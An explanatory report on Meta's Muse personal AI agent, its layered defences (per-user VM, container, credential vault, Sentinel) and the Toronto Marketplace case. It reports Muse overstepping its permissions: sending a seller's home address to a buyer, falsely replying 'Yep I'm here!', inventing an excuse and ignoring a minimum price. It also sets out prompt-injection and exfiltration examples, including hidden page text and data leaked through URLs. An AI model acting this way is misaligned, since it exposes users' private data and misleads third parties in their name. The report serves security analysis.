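# Privacy and security concerns around Meta's Muse agent and the Muse Wonder launch

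## Muse, Muse Wonder and the access they ask for

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It sends email, books travel, buys things and does other tasks for a person, using accounts the person has given it access to. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026. Muse Wonder is a family of language models, which take in text and generate replies or commands. Meta released it on 12 October and intends to run it inside Muse. The names are easy to confuse because Meta also has an older model family, Muse Spark, and a coding product, Muse Code. Muse itself is the agent a person installs, and one of the language models runs it. Inside Meta the agent is called Hatch, and that name still appears in its code, as Sheasha (2026) notes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Meta's technical post on the product.

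Users, reporters and security researchers described several problems with Muse between the launch and early October. They said it gave a home address to a stranger and unexpectedly read private messages on people's Macs. *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem* (James, 2026) describes how Muse sent out a copy of its system files on request. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) describes a flaw that Meta hurried to fix before launch.

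### From chatbot to agent

When a user types a question to a chatbot, a language model writes a reply, and nothing more happens until the user types again.

An agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. A surrounding program, called a harness, gives the model a goal and a list of tools it can call, such as a web browser or a command that searches an inbox. The model responds with a tool call, the harness runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is finished or the agent needs something from the user. Suppose someone asks for a restaurant table for four on Friday. The agent might consult two private sources, the user's calendar and email. It might see in the calendar that the evening is free only after seven, search a booking site for later tables, rule out one restaurant because an old email mentions a friend's nut allergy, and come back with a proposal.

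Muse keeps running this loop after the user closes the app. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, says the agent comes back when something changes or when it needs approval, for example before sending an email or making a purchase. Sheasha adds that Muse can schedule jobs for later, start subagents (further loops that work on parts of a task at the same time) and build tools for itself. Programmers already had agents like this, and OpenClaw was the popular one. The Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* describes Muse as one of the first that a major technology company has offered to a mass market.

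Muse can work in the background because it runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud rather than on the user's phone. A virtual machine is a computer created in software that shares physical hardware with others but is meant to stay isolated from them. Each Muse user gets a separate one, with its own browser, that stores the user's files and the credentials for every connected service. A component called Sentinel, which runs apart from the agent, must approve anything Muse sends out of the machine.

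Mistakes can also do more harm when an AI acts for users instead of just answering them. A user can ignore a bad paragraph from a chatbot, but an agent that misunderstands a request may already have sent the message. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* cites the case of Summer Yue, a Meta employee whose OpenClaw agent deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email.

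Reading also exposes an agent to prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page, email or file that the agent mistakes for instructions. For example, a recipe page could contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to forward the reader's latest emails to an outside address. A person wouldn't see the text, but an agent with the page open and the inbox connected might act on it. Sheasha writes that Meta designed the system assuming the agent may be under attack, and that Muse "can and will still make mistakes".

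Meta also runs a bug bounty for Muse, a programme that pays outside researchers for reporting security flaws privately. The bounty was open only to selected researchers before the launch, and Meta opened it to everyone on 8 September. It offers up to $300,000 for a valid report, including up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user, which suggests that Meta considers such attacks possible.

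### What users can connect

Meta calls a link between Muse and another service a connector. Some connectors only let Muse read, while others also let it act. With email, for instance, the user chooses whether Muse can only read messages or also send them. Axios reports that users can further limit a permission to one task, service or transaction, or to a period of time.

The selection at launch was broad. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* lists Google Workspace (Google's mail, calendar and documents), Ticketmaster, OpenTable, Spotify and Apple Health, and Oman Observer adds the online-shop platform Shopify. Before the launch, Android Authority relayed another outlet's report of an App Store listing that also mentioned the fitness company Peloton, the health-records app HealthEx and users' cars. Sheasha also mentions connections to the home.

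The Mac version came about ten days later. *Meta lleva su IA a tu Mac* (Miranda, 2026) reported on 18 September that it could access files, calendar and messages, among other things. *Meta expands Muse agent connections, launches Muse for Mac* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Meta's assurance that all of this requires the user's explicit permission.

| Connection | What Muse can do with it | Source |
|---|---|---|
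| Email | Read messages; write and send them if the user allows sending | Meta |
| Calendar and documents | Plan around the user's time and draw on material in Google Workspace | Meta, Engadget |
| Payments | Check out through Link, a service built by Stripe, with a card number that works once | Meta |
| Instagram and Facebook | Sort saved recipe videos, turn them into grocery lists, and learn about the user | Engadget, Oman Observer |
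| WhatsApp | Take instructions in an ordinary chat | Meta |
| A Mac | Tidy the downloads folder, find lost files, summarise messages and notes | Hutchinson |

These connections differ in how much they expose. The payment link exposes little. Meta says Muse never sees the real card details, and the number it uses is useless afterwards. An email connection exposes much more. An ordinary inbox holds receipts, medical appointments, password resets and years of letters from other people, and permission to read it covers all of that, whether or not the task requires it. Connecting a Mac exposes still more, because it holds messages, notes and files from many services that its owner may never have thought of connecting one by one.

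Muse can reach services beyond those on the launch list. According to Sheasha, it can write its own connector for any service that offers a programming interface. Where no connector exists, its browser can open websites and fill in forms, using passwords that the user has typed in and that, Meta says, the agent cannot see. Hutchinson reports that in September Meta also invited outside developers to apply to have their apps linked to Muse and possibly listed in a public directory. What any one user's Muse can reach therefore depends on what that user has agreed to since the launch.

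A later option gives the agent less access. *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (Bell, 2026) explains how a user can give the agent its own address and forward it specific messages, keeping the rest of the inbox out of reach. The guide is dated 30 November, almost twelve weeks after the launch. This setup protects more of the user's email but makes the agent less useful, because it cannot notice a message that the user overlooked and never forwarded.

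### Release dates and the model in use

Meta staff had been using the agent since early 2026, by Sheasha's account. The public dates run as follows.

| Date (2026) | Event | Model running Muse |
|---|---|---|
| April | Meta introduces the Muse Spark models | Muse not yet released |
| 2 September | Meta releases Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse not yet released |
| 8 September | Muse launches in the US on iOS, Android and the web | Muse Spark 1.3 |
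| By 18 September | Muse for Mac | Muse Spark |
| By 20 September | Meta opens connectors to outside developers | Muse Spark |
| 12 October | Meta releases Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full to developers and Muse Code users | Muse Spark, with Muse Wonder to follow |
| 21 October | Meta reports more than 10 million Muse accounts | Muse Spark; Muse Wonder possible for subscribers |
| 30 November | Bell's guide to a separate email address for Muse | Muse Spark; Muse Wonder possible for subscribers |

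The April date comes from Riley's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (2026). The release date for version 1.3 comes from Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), in which Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, says the update helps prepare the way for personal agents. Meta's launch announcement names Muse Spark as the model behind Muse but doesn't give a version. *What is Meta Muse?* (2026), an explainer from the software vendor eesel dated the day after the launch, specifies 1.3, which is consistent with a release six days earlier.

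Meta launched Muse on 8 September. Sheasha wrote that day that Meta had just launched it, and Axios covered the announcement as that Tuesday's news. However, Veiga (2026) puts the launch in August in an Associated Press report, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*.

The September incidents therefore all happened before Muse Wonder was public, when Muse ran on Muse Spark. They are evidence about Muse and the older model, but not direct evidence about how Muse Wonder behaves. A flaw in the virtual machine would be relevant whichever model Muse runs on, because the machine is part of the product.

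Whether Muse Wonder has since begun to run inside Muse is harder to establish. Meta wrote in its research post of 12 October, *Muse Wonder* (2026), that the model "will soon power experiences in Muse" and that subscribers would get it first. The newsroom version, Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, repeats the promise, also without a date. Nine days later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, listed Muse and Muse Wonder together among the quarter's milestones, but the statement Veiga quotes does not make clear whether Muse was running on Muse Wonder. No public date for the switch had emerged by early December.

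Paying subscribers may therefore have had Muse Wonder for weeks, or may still be waiting for it. Everyone else is more likely to be using Muse Spark. Meta's research post describes using Muse Wonder to develop "specialized models" for all Muse users at some later point, which suggests that free users may get a related model instead of Muse Wonder itself. The wording is also consistent with Muse Wonder handling harder tasks and another model handling the rest. The date alone does not identify the model involved in an incident after 12 October.

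### Adoption and early reviews

Muse spread quickly. Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026), published on 27 September, cites an estimate by the market-intelligence firm Sensor Tower of about 2.8 million downloads in the first two weeks. By then Muse had topped the free-app charts in both Canada and the United States. Veiga reports that on 21 October, about six weeks after the launch, Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the two countries had set up accounts.

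The two figures measure different things. Sensor Tower estimates downloads from outside the company, while Zuckerberg gave Meta's own count of accounts, and Muse also works on the web without a download. Neither figure shows how many people still use the agent, or how many connected an inbox or a Mac. That last number would matter most for judging how much private data is at stake. Muse's free tier will have helped adoption. Wang told Axios it should be enough for the vast majority of users, and subscriptions for heavy use cost $20 and $100 a month.

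Early reviewers mostly liked Muse. Bell (2026), in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, found "very little learning curve" after a few days of testing. Keverenge (2026), in *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini*, writes that Android Authority's staff found it "surprisingly useful in practice".

Lance Ulanoff makes the fullest case for granting the access in TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*. He considers proactivity Muse's defining feature and says that, unlike ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, it is always running and looking for something its user has missed. He gave it access to his inbox, where it found an important message he had overlooked. Muse drafted a reply, he edited the draft with it, and Muse sent it. He admits to some trepidation and calls handing over his data a "fairly significant leap of faith".

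His example shows why the access is hard to refuse. Muse could find the message he had overlooked only because it could read his other messages too, and a more cautious setting would have removed the ability he praised. Engadget similarly wrote at the launch that what Muse can do depends on how much of their digital life people are willing to open to it. These impressions come from a few technology journalists in the first weeks, all using Muse as it ran on Muse Spark. A short trial is a fair test of whether an agent is useful but a weak test of how often it goes wrong. A fault that affects one user in ten thousand would almost certainly not appear in a handful of reviews, but it would affect a thousand users among 10 million accounts.

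## How Meta says it contains the agent

Sheasha, a vice president at Meta's AI division, describes Muse's defences as they stood at the launch in September 2026, when the agent ran on Muse Spark. Most of them are part of the product rather than the model, so they should remain when Muse Wonder replaces Muse Spark.

Meta trained the model to be aware of prompt injection and built the rest of the system as a series of layers for when that training fails. An ordinary request can pass through all of them. Suppose a roofer emails a Muse user a PDF quote and asks whether Thursday suits her. She tells Muse to accept if the price is under $2,000 and she is free that day. Muse has to open a file from a stranger, check her private calendar and send the roofer a reply.

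### The virtual machine and the inner container

Her instruction goes from the app directly to her own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, which Meta calls Muse Secure VM, over a secure connection. The machine runs Linux and is powerful enough to run code that the agent writes. At this point, none of her data has left the machine.

Giving each user a separate machine guards against attacks by other users, or by someone who has taken over another user's Muse. Such an attack starts on a different machine and should not be able to get into the user's own. Meta promises that "no one else's agent can reach it".

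The separation does not help if an attacker can pose as the owner. The app controls the agent with an authentication token, a temporary string of characters that lets anyone who has it give the agent orders. In September, the security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malware already running on a Mac could steal the token from Muse's Mac app (Columbus, 2026, *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*). Meta fixed the app within a day. The flaw was on the user's computer, where the protections around the virtual machine do not apply.

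Each virtual machine is also divided internally into what Sheasha's post describes as "two isolated security domains on one box". One is a container that Meta calls the runtime cell, which holds the agent's harness, its tools and the user's working files. The other is the host, the rest of the machine, where Meta keeps the security services and the more sensitive data. A container isolates programs less strongly than a virtual machine does, because the programs inside it have their own file system but share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host.

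The container lets Meta give the agent broad powers without giving it control of the whole machine. An agent that installs software and builds its own tools is much more useful with root, the Linux administrator account. On an ordinary computer, root can read every file and stop every program, including any meant to monitor the agent. In Muse's container, Linux maps root to a user on the host machine with no special privileges. A hijacked agent with full control of the container could therefore read or delete its contents, but should not be able to open the credential store or switch off the safety services.

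Meta also removed some abilities that attackers commonly use to break out of containers. Programs in the container cannot inspect the memory of other processes at will or reconfigure the network. They also cannot use io_uring, a fast Linux interface for reading and writing data that has been a frequent source of kernel bugs. The container and the host share a kernel, so a kernel bug is the most obvious way to get from the container to the host.

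The roofer's PDF ends up in this container. If the file exploits a bug in the program that opens it, the attacker's code runs next to the agent and can read the user's working files. The code should not be able to reach her passwords, and it still can't connect freely to the internet. James, who examined files exported from his own Muse, found that it processes video attachments in a separate sandbox, using tools that have no network connection and can access only an input folder and an output folder.

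Breaking out of the container would expose one user's credentials, while escaping the VM could expose other users or Meta itself. Koebler reported that Meta fixed one such VM escape just before launch.

### Classifiers around the model

The language model does not run on the user's virtual machine, so to work out the next step, the harness has to send it her instruction, the roofer's email, the contents of the PDF and probably her appointments for Thursday. Sheasha writes that Muse sends "limited data" out of the machine for this purpose and for telemetry (technical information about how the system is running). In this example, the first private data to leave the machine therefore goes to Meta's model, before anyone has approved a reply.

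A separate service, called hatch-safety in Meta's code, inspects this traffic in both directions. It runs its own models and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and suspicious). It might detect hidden text in the PDF that tells the model to get the user's bank statements, or it might detect from the model's output that the model has started to follow that instruction. Meta runs the service outside the container, so a hijacked agent cannot simply turn it off.

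Classifiers can be wrong, however, because some attacks look like ordinary requests. A line in the PDF that reads "please reply with a copy of your ID so that we can confirm the booking" could be an injected instruction or a clumsy but honest request. The design does not show how often the classifiers judge such cases correctly. How well they protect the agent may also change with the model, because a new model can be easier or harder to fool with text the classifiers miss.

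### Credentials that the agent cannot see

Muse needs to log in to her email account to fetch the roofer's message. Meta says Muse can use stored credentials without seeing them. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reports that the system uses encrypted vaults and surrogate tokens, which stand in for the real credentials. Typically, the agent puts a surrogate token in its request, and a trusted component replaces it with the real credential once the agent can no longer access the request.

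Other AI companies use the same principle. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in an engineering post that if credentials never enter a sandbox, they cannot be stolen from it by an outside attacker, a user or a model that has found an unexpected way to finish its task.

This protection prevents theft of the password but not misuse of the account. If hidden text in the PDF takes over the agent, the attacker cannot steal the user's email password and log in later from another computer. While the hijack lasts, however, the agent can still search her inbox, because she has given Muse permission to do so. The next layer then determines what the attacker can get out.

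### The Sentinel

The Sentinel, Meta's gatekeeper for everything Muse sends out, runs on the user's virtual machine but outside the container. When Muse answers a roofer's email, for example, the Sentinel handles the request to fetch the email, any web page Muse opens to compare prices, and the reply.

The Sentinel can allow each outgoing action, block it or send it to the user for approval, according to Axios. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) reports that the Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises the action and, if it finds none, notifies the user and asks for approval. Muse can propose any action but cannot override the Sentinel's decision.

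In the roofing example, the user connected her calendar and allowed Muse to read it, so a policy presumably covers that step. If she has never authorised Muse to write to this roofer, the Sentinel holds the reply until she approves a request on her phone. The machine then sends the reply using her stored credential, and the mail service and the roofer receive her acceptance of the quote and her availability on Thursday.

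The Sentinel is the layer most likely to stop a hijacked agent from sending data to a stranger. If Muse follows the hidden text in the PDF and tries to forward bank statements to an unknown address, no policy should match, and the user gets a question about an email she never asked for. This protection fails if a policy lets Muse send email to anyone, because that policy would match the attacker's address as well as the roofer's.

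### User approval and approval fatigue

Press accounts differ on when Muse asks for approval. Mathrubhumi reports that the Sentinel requires explicit authorisation before any outgoing action is final. Axios, which spoke to Meta executives, reports that Muse asks about more sensitive actions but goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. An approval that also covers later actions of the same kind is a standing permission, which can be broad or narrow.

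Meta's executives gave approval fatigue as a reason for not having Muse ask every time. People who have to approve every small action start approving without reading, just as they dismiss cookie notices. If Muse asked 40 questions a day, for example, and one in a thousand was about something harmful, the user would see the first harmful request after about 25 days. By then she would have approved roughly a thousand harmless ones, and she would be unlikely to read the harmful one as carefully as she read the first. Asking less often could therefore make her safer, if the remaining questions are the important ones.

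Waiting for approval also slows the agent down. Mathrubhumi points out that such an agent can work only as fast as its user answers notifications. That would defeat much of the purpose of Muse, which Meta sells on its ability to keep working when the app is closed. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes the same dilemma at Microsoft, in an agent that looks after cloud systems. Human review made the agent safer but less autonomous, while standing credentials kept it autonomous but added risk. Microsoft moved control out of the model and into the software around it, and Meta has done something similar with the Sentinel.

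Deciding in advance which actions are sensitive is difficult. Meta counts sending an email as sensitive, but an email that says "Thursday is fine" is much less sensitive than one that contains a passport scan, even if both go to the same person. A standing permission to send emails can cover both, and a hurried user may not notice the difference if the request on her phone shows the recipient and the first line of the message but not all the attachments.

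### The audit trail

After the reply has gone out, the user can check what Muse did. Meta promises "a complete audit trail" of Muse's past and planned actions, and at least one reviewer found it detailed. ClawBeat's *How I AI* (2026), a summary of a review in Lenny's Newsletter, describes an activity feed that lists tool calls, scripts and individual steps. For the roofer's email, such a feed should show that Muse opened the PDF, read Thursday's appointments and sent one message.

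The list of planned actions may help prevent harm, since a user who sees a bad plan in time can cancel it. The record of past actions only helps her discover harm afterward, since she can't recall a sent email, and only if she checks the record. James counted 113 records of subagents in the files from his Muse, and few people will read that many logs.

He found those logs inside the container, where a hijacked agent may be able to change them to hide what an attacker did. The audit trail is most trustworthy if Meta builds it from records on the host, such as the Sentinel's list of what it let through.

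### An authorised agent can still decide badly

These layers protect against some threats much better than others. The virtual machines keep users separate from one another. The container and the credential store limit what an attacker can take after hijacking an agent, and the Sentinel limits where the attacker can send what they take. All of these layers restrict what the agent can reach, but none can ensure that it uses that access sensibly.

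Suppose there is no attack and the roofer's PDF is just a quote. Muse sees in the calendar that the user is away from Wednesday to Sunday, and writes, "Thursday works. Nobody will be home all week, so please use the side gate." Muse has now told a stranger when the house will be empty, even though every layer worked as intended: the user permitted Muse to read the calendar, the roofer is an approved recipient, and the credential stayed in its vault. This kind of failure actually happened during a sale in Toronto, when Muse gave away a home address.

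An attacker can exploit the same gap. A dishonest roofer could use his PDF to get Muse to add a few extra details to a reply that the Sentinel already has grounds to allow. Because nothing would go to an unfamiliar address, a check on the destination would miss the leak, and only a check on the content, by a classifier or the user, could catch it.

Isolation also does not protect users from Meta, which runs the machines. Meta's policies forbid it to look inside a user's virtual machine, but SiliconANGLE reports that a Meta vice president said it technically could. Muse Confidential VM, the version promised for later in 2026, is supposed to remove that ability.

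### Muse and Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Ten months before the launch, Meta gave developers a rule for judging agents like this one. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness" in all large language models. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, the rule allows an agent to have no more than two of three properties within one session. A new session starts with an empty context, so nothing the agent read before can influence it.

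| Property in Meta's rule | How Muse has it in the roofing example |
|---|---|
| A: it can process untrustworthy inputs | It reads an email and a PDF from a stranger |
| B: it can access sensitive systems or private data | It reads her inbox and calendar |
| C: it can change state or communicate externally | It sends a reply that accepts the quote |

The rule works because a serious attack usually needs all three: a way to get the attacker's text in, something worth taking, and a way to send it out or do damage. Meta illustrates this with an imaginary Email-Bot that receives a spam message with instructions to collect the contents of the inbox and mail them to the attacker. The attack fails if the bot reads email only from trusted senders (removing A), if it has no private data (removing B), or if it can write only to trusted recipients or a person checks each draft before it goes out (restricting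 C).

Muse can have all three properties at once, and it needs all of them to do the roofing job. Under the rule, an agent that needs all three in one session should not operate autonomously. It needs at least supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Muse meets that requirement if the user reads the reply and approves it. A narrow standing permission arguably meets it too, because Meta's own example lets Email-Bot write to trusted recipients without a check on each draft. If Muse has permission to email anyone, no person checks the message, and the Sentinel has to serve as the reliable means of validation. Whether Muse then satisfies Meta's rule depends on how reliably the Sentinel judges those messages.

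Muse is also less restricted than another of Meta's examples. An imaginary travel assistant in the 2025 post asks for confirmation of any action. It may open only web addresses that come from trusted sources, never ones it has put together itself. The limit on addresses matters because an agent can leak data just by opening a page. For example, it could add the user's account number to the end of an address on an attacker's site, and the site's owner would find the number in the server's logs. Muse has a general-purpose browser, and its user could not approve every page it loads, so the Sentinel has to catch such leaks by itself.

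Meta anticipated this problem in its 2025 post, where it said that some popular uses would be hard to fit into the rule, such as a background process in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective. Muse is such a process whenever it works with the app closed. Meta preferred software guardrails and human approvals for the time being and said that oversight agents needed further research. It now calls the Sentinel an agent. To the extent that the Sentinel replaces human approval, Muse relies on an approach that Meta was still researching less than a year earlier.

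The rule was always meant to be temporary, and models have become harder to fool since 2025. In a test from July 2026, Trajectory Labs, an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic, attacked coding agents with 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts against three Claude models succeeded. Simon Willison, a software developer whose idea of a "lethal trifecta" helped inspire the rule, has discussed the test and writes that he "would love to believe" that Anthropic has solved the problem.

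If every attempt were independent, zero successes in 720 would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, or one in 240. That rate would be excellent for a programmer who watches the agent work, but less reassuring for an email agent with millions of users, because an attacker can send the same message to all of them. The test used other companies' coding tools, so it is not evidence about Muse Spark. It does show that the premise of Meta's rule may stop being true for some agents, and Muse could one day need less supervision than the rule now requires.

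### Outside evidence and the bug bounty

Most of this account comes from Meta. Outsiders have seen parts of the system, and they have tested few of its promises directly.

| Layer | Evidence from outside Meta | What still rests on Meta's word |
|---|---|---|
| One virtual machine per user | Koebler reported an escape flaw that Meta fixed before launch | That users cannot reach one another's machines |
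| Inner container | James found the scripts that build and start it, and did not demonstrate an escape | That root in the container has no power over the host |
| Safety classifiers | None | That they catch prompt injections |
| Credential storage | James found SSH keys, a type of login credential, in the exported files; he did not establish whether they worked | That Muse never sees users' passwords |
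| Sentinel | James had Muse send 6.8 GB of files to his own Google Drive | That the Sentinel checks everything and Muse cannot override it |
| User approval | The reviewer cited by ClawBeat saw Muse ask before acting on personal data | That it asks before every sensitive action |
| Audit trail | The same reviewer saw a detailed activity feed | That the record is complete |

James' export is the most informative of these, though it does not show that the Sentinel failed. He asked for the files and had connected the Drive account that received them, so he had authorised the transfer in the ordinary sense. But the archive also contained Meta's internal documentation and code, which the company presumably did not intend to hand out. A control that checks only whether the user has permitted a destination would allow such an export. The files also confirm that the container exists and show how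 Meta assembles it, but James notes that they were not enough to audit the whole service.

Meta pays outsiders through its bug bounty to look for remaining flaws. According to Sheasha, Meta had by the launch fixed problems found by researchers in the private version of the programme, by its own staff and by AI agents set to attack Muse.

Meta pays up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user, over 40% of the programme's $300,000 maximum. This suggests that Meta considers prompt injection a serious threat. The large reward also makes sense because all Muse users rely on the same design, so an email that hijacks one agent could probably hijack many others. The higher maximum allows larger rewards for flaws with wider effects, which presumably include VM escapes.

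Both amounts are maximums, so they don't show what Meta has actually paid. The rewards are also for finding attacks. Muse could tell a roofer that a house is empty without anyone attacking it, and a user who notices may have nothing to report that counts as a security flaw.

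## The keyboard sale that gave away a home address

In late September 2026, Muse tried to sell a used keyboard for Matt Robb, a YouTuber in Toronto who reviews consumer technology. It agreed a price with a buyer, sent him Robb's home address and wrongly told him that Robb was home. Muse was running on Muse Spark at the time, and Meta released Muse Wonder about two weeks later. Muse used an account that Robb had connected and a permission that he had given, and no hacking was involved. The argument since then has mostly been about how far that permission went.

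The Guardian reviewed the messages, spoke to both men and published its report on 28 September. Most of the exchange appears in two summaries of the report, Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) and *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. Robb also posted screenshots on Threads, Meta's text-based social network.

### What Robb switched on

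Robb had seen Muse's avatar on Instagram and wondered whether the agent could save him some haggling. He told Grantham-Philips (2026) that he went into it "like a guinea pig", in the Associated Press report *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*. According to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, he planned to let Muse handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace, Meta's site for second-hand goods, for one day.

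The keyboard was a small Logitech model, listed for 15 Canadian dollars. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*, a commentator's reconstruction of the case, gives the most detailed account of the setup. Robb gave Muse his address for pickup, the times buyers could come, and the ways they could pay. He told it to keep its conversations with them "short, casual, and human".

Muse then asked for permission to handle his Marketplace messages, with the options "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always". Robb chose "Allow Always". He took this to mean that Muse could answer buyers without asking him about each message, and wrote on Threads that he chose it "thinking it would still send approvals to accept offers later down the line".

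The choice was understandable, since Marketplace sellers get many messages that ask only whether the item is still for sale, and a one-time permission would presumably have meant a new request for each reply. People also tend to approve such requests by habit. *Meta wants you to trust Muse* (Kantra, 2026) cites a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### The evening of the sale

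On Saturday 26 September, a buyer named Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available. Robb's account immediately replied, "Yep still available!" Usman offered $10, and the account accepted and sent him the street address of Robb's apartment building.

Several hours later, at about 9:15pm, Usman arrived there with his wife and daughter. He wrote that he was outside and sent a photo of the door. At 9:27 the account replied, "Yep I'm here!" Nobody came down. Usman wrote that the seller shouldn't have wasted his time if he didn't want to sell. He left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

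About an hour later the account apologised to him, with the excuse that the seller had "got tied up", and offered to try again another day.

The exact times come from a summary that Muse gave Robb afterwards. He posted a screenshot of it, which *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* describes (Constantin, 2026). The times fit the Guardian's figure of a 20-minute wait. Usman had already been waiting for 12 minutes when the false reply arrived, and he stayed for another 11. Without that reply, the family might have gone home sooner.

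The messages are good evidence of what Robb's account sent, but they cannot show what he knew or had agreed to, because they all went out under his name. The evidence for that is Robb's own description of events, the explanation Muse generated for him, and what Meta told him after looking into it.

### When Robb found out, and Muse's explanation

Robb says he knew nothing about Usman, the deal or the visit while they were happening. Reports differ on when he found out. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian report, he never received notice of the transaction or the meeting. Constantin reports that Muse told Robb late that night, and that Robb later wrote on X that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer had already shown up. These versions are compatible if Robb meant that he had no notice in time to act.

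Muse had already sent the apology by the time of the summary in Robb's screenshot, so Robb could not give Usman the real explanation first. He first wrote to Usman about 24 hours later, saying that Muse "literally took control of my Facebook marketplace" and had given out his address without his knowledge. The two eventually made up, Grantham-Philips reports.

When Robb asked Muse why it had shared the address, it replied that he had entered a pickup location on 24 September and had separately approved automatic replies. It said it had "incorrectly treated those two things as permission" to put the address in messages to buyers, and that it had never asked for consent.

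Muse's reply is weak evidence of what went wrong, although many headlines and retellings treated it as a confession. When a language model explains its earlier behaviour, it generates a plausible account from the conversation and any records it can read, and it may lean towards agreeing with a user who is obviously upset. The reply is most useful for the two facts in it that other evidence supports: Robb entered the address, and he approved automatic replies. It is not reliable evidence of whether combining the two was a mistake by the model or the way Meta had built the feature.

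### Meta's response

David Singleton responded for Meta on X, writing that he had contacted Robb to investigate. SiliconANGLE identifies Singleton as vice president of engineering for consumer products at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division. He wrote that when Meta had looked into similar reports with users in the past, it had "consistently learned that Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". He also said he would love to help and work out what was going on.

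His statement was about earlier reports, and he made it before Meta had finished looking into this one. His expectation was still reasonable, because people forget what they have agreed to and Meta can see records that a user posting on Threads cannot. But readers could easily take the statement as a conclusion about Robb's case, and Robb disputed it. According to IT之家, Robb confirmed at the time that Singleton had contacted him but said he had heard nothing after the first reply.

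They spoke in the following days, and Robb's account changed. He now said that "Allow Always" had let Muse answer all his future Marketplace messages using the information he had provided, including his address. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) adds that the permission covered a reply template containing the address, which Robb learned when he went through the activity with Meta. The same article quotes Singleton as saying that Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls". EconoTimes is a small outlet, so the quotation deserves some caution, though it fits what Robb says Meta told him.

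By October, the two sides disagreed about less than their first posts had suggested. Both accepted that Muse asked for permission and that Robb gave it. Robb objected that he had agreed to let Muse send replies, and a stranger had come to his door as a result. If the template account is right, Muse's "I never asked for consent" and Singleton's "correctly asked for permission" can both be true, because Muse had asked for permission to send messages but not to send Usman the address.

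Meta's defence is weaker for another of Robb's listings. He had set a minimum price, and Muse appeared to tell a buyer that he would accept $100 less. Clearer wording on a permission prompt would not have prevented this, because Muse already had a direct instruction and did not follow it. Meta acknowledged the error to the Associated Press without further comment.

### How far "Allow Always" reached

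A standing permission saves the user from answering the same question repeatedly, but someone has to decide which later actions it covers. Muse did at least five different things under Robb's permission, and the case that Robb authorized them is much stronger for some than for others.

| What Muse did | Did the permission plausibly cover it? | Could Robb undo it? | Did it call for a new request? |
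|---|---|---|---|
| Replied that the keyboard was available | Yes, this is what he switched on | Yes, with another message | No |
| Accepted $10 | Arguably, though Robb expected to approve offers | Yes, until the handover, at the cost of an annoyed buyer | Yes, unless he had set a minimum price in advance |
| Sent the home address | Arguably, since he had entered it as the pickup location | No | Yes, for each buyer |
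| Wrote "Yep I'm here!" | No, since permission to reply is not permission to invent facts | Only in part, because a quick correction would have shortened the wait | Yes, unless Muse knew where he was |
| Sent an apology with a made-up excuse | The reply perhaps, the excuse no | Yes, and Robb corrected it a day later | Yes, and there was no hurry |

Meta has a fair argument about the address, since sellers enter a pickup location so that buyers can find it. If Robb had given a human assistant the address and asked them to deal with buyers, he would have little reason to complain that the assistant gave it to one. He had also supplied collection times, although it is unclear whether they included 9:15pm on a Saturday.

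But a competent assistant would have told Robb that someone was coming. Usman's visit required Robb to be at home with the keyboard, which only Robb could ensure. Muse had permission to write messages and used it to commit him to an appointment. In *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, a post for the security company Malwarebytes, Arntz (2026) identifies the wider risk that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or to commit its user to a meeting in person.

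The address is also the only item in the table that Robb could not take back. He could have cancelled the deal or replaced the keyboard, but a stranger would still know where he lives. The harm this time was small. Usman was a real buyer who had brought his family, he knew the building but not the flat, and Robb says the building has security. Robb said it could have gone much worse "if some stranger turned up to someone more vulnerable's house".

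#### Two approvals that combine into a third

Neither of Robb's choices was reckless by itself. An address that an agent stores and never sends is fairly safe, and so are automatic replies that contain nothing private. Together, the two choices exposed his address, and Robb never saw a prompt about the combination.

The number of possible disclosures grows quickly as people use an agent for more things. Someone who has told Muse ten private facts and given it standing permission to write in five places has created 50 possible disclosures. They may have thought carefully about each fact and each permission without considering any of the combinations. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that using an agent is like handing someone "your keys and a to-do list". Robb assumed that Muse would use its access only for the tasks he gave it.

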